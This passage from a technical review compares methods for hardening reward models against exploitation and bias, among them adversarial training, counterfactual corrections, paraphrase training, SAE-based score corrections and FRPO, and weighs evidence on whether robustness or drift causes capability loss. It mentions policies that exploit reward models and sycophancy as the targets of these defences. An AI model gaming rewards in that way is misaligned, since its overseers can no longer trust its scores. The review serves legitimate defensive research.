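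The two measures of quality also moved in opposite directions. Helpfulness fell, but the win rate against the starting model rose from 62.3% under plain PPO to 66.2% with Adv-RM and 64.8% with the retrained reward model. If the reward models had become much worse at judging responses in general, both measures should have fallen. The helpfulness score may give some credit for agreeing with the user, so a policy could lose points by becoming less sycophantic. That can't be the whole explanation, because the audited policy was even less sycophantic and scored 78.6.

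The audited policy also provides the best evidence that retraining did some damage. It learned from the original reward model, and its Auditor trained on responses from the same Hacker, yet it was 8.2 points more helpful than the policy trained on the retrained model, so low sycophancy does not require low helpfulness. Some of the difference may be forgetting, especially if the retraining used only the Hacker's responses. Beigi and colleagues describe it as "standard preference fine-tuning", which leaves unclear whether they mixed in the original data. But auditing also lowered the reward of individual suspect responses throughout policy training, and this may suppress exploits better than retraining does, even if the retrained model's preferences were intact.

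Testing the reward models on outside pairs, alongside a control retrained on harmless responses, would help to separate these explanations. If the original model, the retrained model and the control were equally accurate, the next step would be to put their scores on the same scale and train the policies again. Tamber and colleagues rescaled the scores using the average and spread of each reward model's scores for the starting policy's responses. Differences in scale are therefore less likely to distort their comparison of policies, in which the hardened reward models did slightly better.

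## Does correcting one known bias leave other preferences intact?

Adv-RM and REFORM search for whatever errors a reward model has. Developers can also start from a bias they already know about, such as a preference for long answers, and train against it. The correction can go too far, because people sometimes want long answers, lists and technical terms. Such corrections have raised average benchmark accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others. Even when the average barely changes, the model may be making new errors.

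### Teaching a reward model to dislike jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They corrected for each one with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training pairs where one response is rewritten to show more of that feature but is otherwise kept as similar as possible.

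Suppose that, for the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", people preferred an answer about heart health, muscles and stress to one about blood pressure and weight, and neither used jargon. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer in terms such as "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the new training pair marks the preferred answer as better than the rewritten one. If the preferred answer scored 2.0, the rejected answer scored 1.0 and the jargon adds 1.5 points, the rejected answer now scores higher, at 2.5. The loss for the pair rises from 0.31 to 0.97, and training reduces it by lowering the score that jargon adds.

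The researchers fine-tuned four existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. They then tested the models on 100 pairs per feature, each containing two versions of one response that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair. In the table, disagreement is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority chose different responses. All changes are in percentage points.

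| Feature | Change in how often models prefer it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Average RewardBench scores barely changed. Correcting length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the average RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

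### Why the correction went too far

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and sycophantic responses less often than people did. Weakening either preference moved the models away from human judgement.

For lists, let $a$ be the share of pairs on which only the model prefers the list, and $b$ the share on which only people do. Disagreement is $a+b$, and the difference between the model's rate of choosing lists and the human rate is $a-b$. Before the correction, the two rates were about equal and disagreement was 12.6%, so $a$ and $b$ were both about 6.3%. After it, the model's rate was 10 points below the human rate and disagreement was 17.3%, so $a$ was about 3.7% and $b$ about 13.7%. The correction removed some undeserved preferences for lists but added nearly three times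 as many undeserved preferences against them.

The training pairs make this outcome likely because the feature always appears in the worse response of a counterfactual pair, so a model can keep lowering its loss by penalising the feature more heavily. The pairs contain no information about how often people want a list.

To limit the shift away from normal data, the researchers added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations, when correcting for lists and jargon, but none for the other three features. Disagreement fell for jargon but rose for lists, so the added examples did not reliably prevent overcorrection. Overcorrection might have been worse without them, but the researchers did not test this.

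The evidence for overcorrection is also statistically weak. The intervals for both increases include zero, although a paired test would probably have given narrower ones, since these treat the scores before and after training as independent. The explanation is still useful because developers can check how often people prefer a feature before training a reward model against it. Length and jargon passed that check. In the joint correction, the models' preference for longer responses fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%, and their preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%.

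### Training on paraphrases

Reward models can also be too sensitive to wording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some alterations, such as paraphrasing, aim to keep the meaning. Others, such as adding ten quotation marks to each side of both responses, make both worse in the same way, so neither gains an advantage. For alterations that might distort the meaning, such as repeated machine translation, the researchers discarded versions that a similarity measure rated too far from the original.

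Leading reward models, some with accuracies of 95% or more on RewardBench, fell below 50% under many of the alterations. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. One alteration swapped the two formats, which lowered accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case. Of the seven conventional reward models tested, the one with the best RewardBench score was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 alterations.

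To make a reward model less sensitive, Wu and colleagues trained it on paraphrases alone. Their data gave each response $y$ a human score $s$, and a language model wrote a paraphrase $\tilde y$. The loss for each response was

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, and the second penalizes differences between the two scores, as in the paraphrase training that Tamber and colleagues tested. The table compares this model ($\alpha = 10$) with one trained in the standard way. "Altered" accuracy covers all reWordBench alterations that apply to a category.

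| Category | Ordinary, standard | Ordinary, paraphrase-trained | Altered, standard | Altered, paraphrase-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The training also made the model more resistant to alterations it had not been trained on. Excluding paraphrases, the average drop in accuracy from an alteration shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points in the chat category and from 21.9 to 16.6 in reasoning. But ordinary accuracy fell in all four categories. Both models started from the same language model and learned from the same human scores, so the difference between them reflects a trade-off rather than forgetting.

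Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on the altered pairs a better guide to quality than accuracy on the original benchmark, where a model can do well by overfitting to quirks. A model that stops relying on boxed answers could lose points without becoming worse at mathematics. That cannot explain the safety results, where accuracy fell on both the ordinary and the altered pairs. The 5.7-point drop on the ordinary pairs exceeds the unpaired margin of error, about 3.9 points if the category has its standard 740 pairs. The researchers point out that their training data contained no explicit safety examples, but it also contained no explicit code or arithmetic, and accuracy on the altered reasoning pairs still improved.

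A comparison model trained on the same paraphrases as extra scored examples, but without the penalty, had an ordinary safety accuracy of 79.8%. Most of the safety loss therefore occurred without the penalty. The paraphrases may have introduced errors, since an automatic rewrite can change a response's quality even though the response keeps its original score.

The losses did not make the reward model less useful for choosing responses. When Wu and colleagues used each model to pick the best of 64 responses, or to select training examples for a policy, language-model judges preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained model, in up to 59% of comparisons.

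### When the bias was already causing errors

Correcting a bias can also raise ordinary accuracy. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) targets any feature that makes a response look good regardless of the request, such as length or bold type. The method doesn't require a list of these features and creates new training pairs using responses from other prompts.

Suppose the data include a plain answer about exercise and a long, neatly formatted answer about taxes. The method marks the plain answer as better for the exercise question and the long one as better for the tax question. Neither answer's formatting changes between the two comparisons, so only their relevance to the question can explain the labels. If neither response answers the question, the method marks the pair as a tie.

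In the original data, the preferred response was the longer one in about 60% of pairs. The researchers added about 1.7 million new pairs to 700,000 original pairs, for a total of 2.4 million. If longer responses won half of the new pairs, they would win only about 53% overall. The actual data were even more balanced, probably because the researchers kept only new pairs that the original reward model had misjudged by a wide margin. They then trained a new model on the combined data with the same recipe. The margins below are calculated from the benchmark's standard category sizes.

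| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | RRM | Change in points | Unpaired 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% | −1.26 | ±2.4 |
| Chat-Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% | +14.03 | ±6.3 |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% | +5.36 | ±4.0 |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% | −3.96 | ±1.9 |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% | +3.54 | ±2.0 |

The ordinary model did little better than guessing on Chat-Hard, where the worse response is often the more polished one. Removing a bias changes a verdict only when the bias had outweighed the model's other evidence. On such a pair, either the biased verdict or the new one is right. If these pairs make up a share $m$ of the test and the biased verdict is right in a share $u$ of them, accuracy changes by

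$$m(1-u)-mu=m(1-2u).$$

Suppose $m$ is 20%. If the more polished response is better in only 20% of those pairs, as might happen on a test of tempting wrong answers, removing the bias raises accuracy by 12 points. If the more polished response is better in 60% of them, accuracy falls by 4 points. The same correction can therefore improve accuracy in one category and reduce it in another without the model forgetting anything.

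This may explain the small drop in chat, but the loss in reasoning is harder to explain. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that superficial features affect judgements of mathematics and code less. That would explain why reasoning didn't improve, but not why it fell by four points. The new pairs may also mostly reward relevance. They rank even a rejected solution above an answer to a different question, so the model gets a lot of practice at telling relevant responses from irrelevant ones and proportionally less at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. A control model trained on the same number of additional ordinary pairs would help test this.

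The average also depends on how RewardBench weights its categories. Chat-Hard has about a third as many pairs as reasoning, but the two categories count equally. If every pair counted equally, the gain would be about 1.4 points instead of 3.5.

Policies trained with the corrected reward model wrote shorter responses, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Their win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5% when adjusted for length, but only from 41.1% to 43.3% without the adjustment. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* also reports that *RRM*'s extra pairs were effective in its experiments.

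### Correcting the score without retraining

All these methods change weights that the reward model uses for every judgement. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Altered responses that fool the reward model tend to activate features that ordinary responses rarely activate.

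The study tests two ways of using this difference. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features whose activity rises most when responses are altered, and the reward model's later layers then process the changed activity. Residual correction lets the reward model finish its work and adds a learned adjustment $c$ to its score:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x,y).$$

The adjustment is a weighted combination of the features. Training pushes it towards zero on unaltered pairs and towards restoring the correct ranking on altered ones.

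The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on pairs about harmlessness. The alterations either paraphrase the responses or add stock phrases to them. Held-out phrases use different wording from those in training, and held-out paraphrases come from a different language model. The test contains only pairs that the reward model ranked correctly before the alteration and incorrectly after it, so without a defence the model's accuracy is 100% on unaltered pairs and 0% on altered ones.

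| Alteration | Steering, unaltered | Steering, altered | Correction, unaltered | Correction, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added phrases, seen | 83.9% | 25.2% | 96.1% | 81.3% |
| Added phrases, held out | 81.6% | 30.7% | 96.9% | 68.7% |
| Paraphrases, seen | 85.8% | 29.5% | 93.8% | 20.5% |
| Paraphrases, held out | 86.0% | 17.8% | 96.9% | 17.8% |

Residual correction worked well against added phrases, including new ones, but repaired only about a fifth of the errors caused by paraphrases. The held-out alterations came from the same two families as the training ones, so the results are little evidence of how the method would handle an entirely different kind of attack. Judges, too, can be hardened against one family of attack inputs and still make the same errors on others.

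The original model ranked only 61.9% of the unaltered harmlessness pairs correctly, and the accuracy test excludes the rest. The test can therefore detect correct rankings that the defence made wrong, but not errors that the defence corrected.

On RewardBench 2, a broader test, the original model scored 87.0%. With residual correction, it scored 87.1% after training on paraphrases and 86.4% after training on added phrases. Steering lowered the score to about 81% in both cases. Steering against paraphrases reduced accuracy on precise instruction-following from 61.2% to 40.0%, but slightly raised the safety score, from 95.1% to 95.8%.

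Suppressing the chosen features may not be the main cause of steering's side effects. Another reward model ranked 84.8% of unaltered pairs correctly when steered against paraphrases, and 86.7% when 200 random features were suppressed instead. Steering also replaces the model's internal activity with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of it, which could lose information no matter which features are suppressed.

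Neither method can cause forgetting in the reward model's weights, and a developer can restore the original scores by switching the defence off. But tests should use the corrected scores, as with the discounted rewards of Beigi and colleagues.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, took an intermediate approach and edited only the reward model's final layer. This layer multiplies the model's internal summary of a response by a list of weights $w$ to produce the score. For a known weakness, the researchers found the average direction $v$ in which the summary moves from a sound response to a flawed one that fools the model. With a single direction of length 1, the edit is

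$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha(w\cdot v)\,v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{\text{new}}\cdot v=(1-\alpha)(w\cdot v).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the direction's effect on the score. With $\alpha$ above 1, the model penalises what it used to reward. The researchers usually edited three or four directions at once and chose values of $\alpha$ between 1.10 and 2.50 for their eight reward models. These values are all above 1, so every edit risked the same overcorrection as in the experiment on lists.

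They compared this with fine-tuning on a mixture of five ordinary preference pairs for every adversarial one. Average accuracy on the targeted weaknesses across the eight models was 62.3% originally, 69.6% after fine-tuning and 86.2% after editing. Fine-tuning also improved accuracy on other weaknesses in all eight models. Editing improved it in five and lowered it by 0.4 to 1.9 points in the other three, although the paper's text describes an improvement in all eight.

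Editing also raised accuracy in some subjects and lowered it in others. On RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs put style and correctness in conflict, one 3-billion-parameter model improved from 53.0% to 56.6% overall. Its chat accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3%, while its mathematics accuracy fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. The researchers had used RM-Bench scores to choose $\alpha$, so the overall gain is not independent evidence of improvement.

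### What an unchanged average can show

An unchanged average is good evidence against a large loss across most kinds of request. If a correction had lowered accuracy by five points in every RewardBench category, the average would have fallen by five points, well beyond its margin of error of about two points.

The average is much less sensitive to errors involving one feature. Suppose list formatting decides the verdict in 5% of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, and a correction raises the error rate on those pairs by 4.7 points, the increase Bharadwaj and colleagues measured. The model would get about seven more pairs wrong, and its accuracy would fall by 0.2 points. Even a paired test would probably miss a change that small. A policy trained on the model's scores could still learn to avoid lists when a user would find them helpful.

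Developers can look for this problem by testing the reward model on two sets of human-labelled pairs, one in which the better response has the feature, such as a list, and one in which the worse response does. Suppose a model ranks 90% of pairs correctly when the list is better and 60% when the list is worse. If both figures are 75% after the correction, the average is unchanged and the model is less biased towards lists, but it now misranks a quarter of the pairs in which the list is better, up from a tenth.

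## Is the loss caused by robustness itself or by how far training moves the model?

A hardened model may do worse at ordinary tasks for either of two reasons. Robustness may conflict with capability, as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which case every successful defence would reduce capability. Or the loss may come from drift, which is how far fine-tuning moves a model's behaviour from where it started. If drift is the cause, harmless training on equally narrow data, with equally large updates and no replay, would do the same damage.

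Robustness and drift can cause the loss together. In Mi and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of classifiers that learned all the classes together. Drift can't explain that loss, because there was no earlier model to drift from. It is unclear how much drift adds when developers harden an existing model, as they usually do with language models. If drift adds most of the loss, they can keep the defence and limit how far training moves the model.

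### How well drift predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared teaching a model new tasks by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce supplied answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers the model produces itself. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty.

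Training settings affect both learning and forgetting, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only with substantial losses on those benchmarks, and the losses were largest after training on mathematics.

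To find out what determines the loss, they turned to a network small enough to retrain many times. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the new model $\pi$, averaged over inputs $x$ from the new task:

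$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
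| Change in internal activity, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

A developer can calculate $D$ without data from the old tasks, which is useful when a model has too many abilities to test. The prediction was less accurate for the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

The training method affected forgetting only through the answers it led the model to learn. For the digit task, the researchers worked out which set of fully correct labels required the smallest KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same result as reinforcement learning.

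None of these tasks involved an attack, so applying the finding to adversarial training is an inference. The inference would be wrong if training on adversarial examples did damage that training on harmless examples, at the same KL divergence, does not. The study also leaves open why a larger change on the new task disrupts old abilities, and whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

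### Why a model's own answers move it less

Suppose the original model sees a handwritten 4 and answers "4" with probability 0.4, "8" with probability 0.1 and some odd digit with probability 0.5. Reinforcement learning samples these answers and makes the even ones more likely. If it removes the odd answers and keeps the others in proportion, the new probabilities are 0.8 for "4" and 0.2 for "8". Supervised fine-tuning on labels that always say "8" would be just as correct. With natural logarithms and the new model first, the KL divergences are

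$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.4}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1}=0.69 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{1}{0.1}=2.30.$$

Training on the supplied labels moves the model more than three times as far for the same accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping the correct answers in their original proportions always gives the smallest possible divergence. Under further assumptions, they also prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest fully successful policy. The proofs use the divergence with the new model as the first argument, but the best predictor of forgetting has the original model first. Both orders predicted forgetting almost equally well in the digit task, so the mismatch may not matter much in practice.

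Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely. The researchers tested this difference separately from the source of the answers in the chemistry task. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while a method that used another model's wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on where the answers came from, rather than on whether training made wrong answers less likely.

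The evidence from defences is mixed on whether this extends to attacks. COPA forgot earlier prompt injections when it used DPO on stored responses but not when it used GRPO on fresh ones, as the drift explanation predicts. In He and colleagues' experiment, however, the model trained by reinforcement learning against fixed attacks completed 43 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 48 after supervised fine-tuning. The difference is well within sampling error, but reinforcement learning gave no visible protection in this experiment. A model whose outputs change little on the training prompts may still do worse on other tasks if it has learned to reject anything that looks like an attack.

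### Losses without any attack

Reward models can lose ability during ordinary preference training. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that score generated images. Such a model has to judge both whether an image matches the prompt and whether people would like it. They tested the first ability by pairing one image with a correct and an incorrect description and checking which description scored higher.

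HPSv3, a popular image reward model, started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that can interpret images. Training on more than a million preference pairs raised its accuracy on a separate set of human preferences from 56.6% to 66.8%, but its average accuracy on the description tests fell from 89.4% to 76.5%.

The researchers reproduced the loss in a smaller Qwen model using about 120,000 preference pairs. They also trained a version on a mixture that included CrossPairs, which are training pairs in the same format as the description tests. For example, a pair might show a picture of a black mug holding red liquid with two descriptions, the correct one and "a red mug with black liquid". Because both descriptions go with the same image, the model can't find the right answer by judging how attractive the picture is.

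| Test | Original model | Preference pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Descriptions, average of eight tests | 85.4% | 78.4% | 85.3% |
| Object positions (WhatsUp) | 91.2% | 73.2% | 92.2% |
| Spatial relations (CV-Relation) | 87.3% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| Counting (CV-Count) | 60.4% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

The seven-point average loss in the second column occurred without adversarial examples. If a hardened reward model showed the same loss, the defence would not necessarily be the cause.

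CrossPairs restored the average without lowering preference accuracy, but accuracy on CV-Relation fell even further than under preference training alone. Counting improved well beyond its original level, and the CrossPairs included counting exercises, so part of the recovery in the average is new learning that offsets a remaining loss.

The fine-tuned model may also have kept more of the original model's visual ability than its scores suggest. The researchers scored the original model by how likely it was to answer "Yes" when asked whether an image was a good match for a description. The fine-tuned model's score came from a new layer, which starts with random weights and may fail to use information that the rest of the model still contains.

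Two findings fit this explanation. Early versions of the fine-tuned model did worse on the description tests than later ones, which would be surprising if training were steadily erasing visual ability. When the researchers kept the "Yes" probability as the score and trained that instead of a new output layer, visual understanding began near its original level and declined only mildly, though preference accuracy was about two points lower. Lost visual ability and a badly trained output layer would both harm a policy trained on the scores, but a developer might be able to repair the output layer without restoring the old weights.

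### Training a model to withstand later training

Harmless fine-tuning can also undo a defence. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to respond safely, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with a range of settings. Safety and general helpfulness both declined as KL divergence grew, and the larger models lost less. Helpfulness dropped sharply in every model at a divergence of about 0.3 per token.

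Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), treats the later training as the adversary. It looks for a policy $\pi$ that would still earn a high reward $r$ after the most damaging change within a KL distance $\rho$:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{Q:\,\text{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,[r(y)].$$

Here $Q$ is the policy after the later training. The most damaging $Q$ shifts probability towards responses with low rewards, so a policy is vulnerable if it already writes such responses fairly often. For a chosen sensitivity $\lambda$, the problem reduces to maximising

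$$-\lambda\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}\big],$$

together with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose one policy always earns 0.7, while another earns 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.2$, however, the formula gives 0.7 for the first and 0.32 for the second, so FRPO would choose the consistent policy.

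In one test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and then on programming. Mathematics accuracy fell from 73.0% to 42.3% with ordinary GRPO, but only to 64.5% with FRPO at the best of seven values of $\lambda$. Both models ended with a programming score of about 62%, so the FRPO model did not retain more mathematics by learning less programming.

In the safety experiments, once later training had moved the models a moderate distance, FRPO models kept more of their safety reward than GRPO models at the same KL divergence. Drift may still predict how much a particular model forgets, but how much it loses per unit of drift depends on how it was trained beforehand.

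FRPO's protection also seems to have reduced general capability only a little. The researchers adjusted training so that the GRPO and FRPO models both moved about 0.1 per token from the original. The table shows scores for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model before any later fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Original | Safety training with GRPO | Safety training with FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 50.5% | 48.4% | 48.7% |
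| MMLU, knowledge | 55.0% | 54.9% | 55.2% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 39.6% | 34.4% | 36.6% |
| HumanEval, programming | 28.7% | 32.3% | 31.1% |

FRPO scored higher than GRPO on three benchmarks and solved two fewer of the 164 problems on the fourth. So at equal drift, extra robustness to later training came with no visible loss of general capability. This robustness is different from resistance to jailbreaks, and both models had learned from harmful prompts, so the comparison doesn't measure how much capability safety training itself removes.

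Other defences did make models harder to fine-tune. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned two hardened Llama 3 models on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions and answers. Llama-3-TAR had been trained against simulated harmful fine-tuning, and Llama-3-derta against jailbreaks. In both, the fine-tuning loss jumped at the start, and they fitted the new data less well than the other models. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama-3-TAR's helpfulness score fell to about 0.1.

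Robustness itself may be the cause, because a defence that blocks harmful changes to the weights may block useful ones too. But the FRPO model fitted Alpaca about as well as the GRPO model and an ordinary Llama 3.1. FRPO had an easier task, though, because it was tested against incidental damage from harmless data, while Llama-3-TAR was designed to resist someone deliberately training it to do harm. The Alpaca evidence consists only of loss curves for models with different training histories, which is not enough to establish that the hardening caused the difference.

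### Ways to limit the damage

If drift causes much of the loss, methods that hold a model near its starting point should help. A reward model still has to move somewhat, though, as Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) showed in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Their method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), keeps the layer that predicts the next word alongside the new scoring layer. Both layers use the same internal representation of the text, and training minimises

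$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{BT}+\alpha\,L_{\text{text}},$$

where $L_{BT}$ is the ordinary preference loss and $\alpha$ sets the balance. In the version that worked most reliably, $L_{\text{text}}$ falls when the model gives a higher probability to the preferred response. The idea is that errors from the randomly initialised scoring layer can otherwise distort what the language model learned in pretraining. The table gives the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 400,000 pairs.

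| Test | Only scoring layer trained | Ordinary training | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 63.8% | 72.1% | 73.2% |
| HHH-Alignment, outside data | 66.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| MT-Bench, outside data | 69.5% | 71.2% | 73.4% |

The model in the first column had no drift in its underlying language model, but it was the least accurate on all three tests. GRM helped more on outside data than on held-out pairs, and even more when training data were scarce. With 40,000 pairs, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average on RewardBench from 68.2% to 78.3%, mostly because reasoning accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. With 400,000 pairs, the average rose from 76.3% to 79.5%.

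These results show that keeping a text-generation loss can help a reward model generalize better, but they don't show that reduced drift is the reason. Yang, Ding and colleagues did not compare KL divergences, and training the model to predict good responses may help simply by giving it more to learn from. They also did not train the reward model on adversarial examples.

Another remedy works after training. Weight averaging combines the original weights $\theta_0$ with the new weights $\theta$:

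$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight keeps half of its change. Lin, Lin and colleagues compared this averaging with other remedies in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), using a 3-billion-parameter model trained to be helpful and harmless. The model's translation and reading comprehension got worse as its reward rose during training. Early stopping, penalties on changes to weights or outputs, low-rank updates and averaging reduced these losses but also lowered the reward. Averaging offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others, and also did better than a KL penalty in PPO.

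Averaging even beat replay on two of three groups of benchmarks, although the paper is inconsistent about which two. The replayed data was four times the size of the preference training data but only about 0.03% of the pretraining data. Such a small sample may contain few examples of any particular skill.

In the image reward models, averaging did not help. Su and colleagues found that the averaged models had worse visual understanding than a straight line between the two endpoints would predict, especially when the mixture was mostly the original model. They kept the scoring layer from the fine-tuned model in every mixture. That layer was trained on the fine-tuned model's internal activity, so it may have worked poorly on activity closer to the original model's. If so, the failure is weak evidence about averaging in models whose output layer exists before fine-tuning.

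Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the form of the update by freezing each weight matrix and adding the product of two much smaller matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an update of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in the full matrix. In the image reward models, LoRA preserved slightly more visual understanding but reduced preference accuracy, and none of the settings came close to the original model. The FRPO experiment, in which mathematics accuracy fell from 73.0% to 42.3%, also used LoRA, with rank 16.

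A small update in this sense can still produce a large change in behaviour. The digit experiment is consistent with this, since changes in weights predicted forgetting much less accurately than changes in outputs did. Le and colleagues instead used a penalty to limit drift in the model's internal representation, which modestly improved accuracy on outside data.

Developers can also choose training data to reduce forgetting. Kim and colleagues propose selecting preference pairs to reduce the alignment tax. Developers have less room to do this when training a defence, because the pairs that require the largest changes to the model may contain the attacks it has to learn to resist.

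### Comparing models that have moved equally far

Controls matched by the number of training steps can't separate the two explanations. If a hardened model loses more general capability than its control, robustness itself may be the cause, or the adversarial examples may have produced larger weight updates. In the second case, the control would lose as much if it were trained until its weights had moved as far.

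In Mi and colleagues' explanation of forgetting, attacks enlarge the corrections that each training step makes. This makes it plausible that adversarial training causes forgetting largely by moving the model further from where it started.

An experiment to test this would match the models by KL divergence instead:

1. Harden one copy of a model and train another on harmless examples that also require it to change its answers.
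2. Save many versions of each during training.
3. Measure how far each version has moved from the original on a common set of ordinary prompts that appear in neither the training data nor the transfer test.
4. Compare hardened and harmlessly trained versions with the same KL divergence on the same transfer test.
5. Repeat the comparison with stronger and weaker defences.

If the hardened model loses no more capability than the harmlessly trained one at the same divergence, that would favour the drift explanation. A larger loss would show that the adversarial examples do extra harm, but not that robustness requires that harm, since poor examples could also teach misleading surface cues. The last step helps distinguish these possibilities, because if robustness itself causes the extra loss, that loss should grow as the attack success rate falls, even though the divergence stays the same.

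The harmless task needs careful choice because a successful defence can't avoid moving the model on the attacks themselves. Suppose a model complies with a jailbreak 90% of the time before hardening and 5% of the time afterwards. Whatever else changes, the KL divergence on that prompt must be at least

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.05}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.95}=2.38.$$

Training on harmless examples that the model already answers correctly would not require a comparable change. A fairer control might be trained to reverse a harmless habit, for example by answering in prose when it would normally give a list. Measuring drift only on each model's own training task would also be misleading, because the two tasks differ.

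For a reward model, the researchers could calculate the KL divergence between the preference probabilities $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$ implied by the old and new scores for each pair. They would first need to put the scores on a common scale, because halving every score would otherwise count as movement even though every pair kept the same ranking.

None of the studies discussed here ran this experiment. Sabbaghi and colleagues matched KL divergence, but both of their models had safety training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* compared harmful and harmless training pairs, but matched the number of steps. The CLIP result for PMG-AFT is more suggestive, because the hardened model's average clean accuracy ended slightly above that of a model fine-tuned on unaltered images without PMG-AFT's penalty on drift. A hardened model can therefore lose less accuracy than one trained on unaltered images,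 but we can't tell whether drift explains the difference without knowing how far each model moved.
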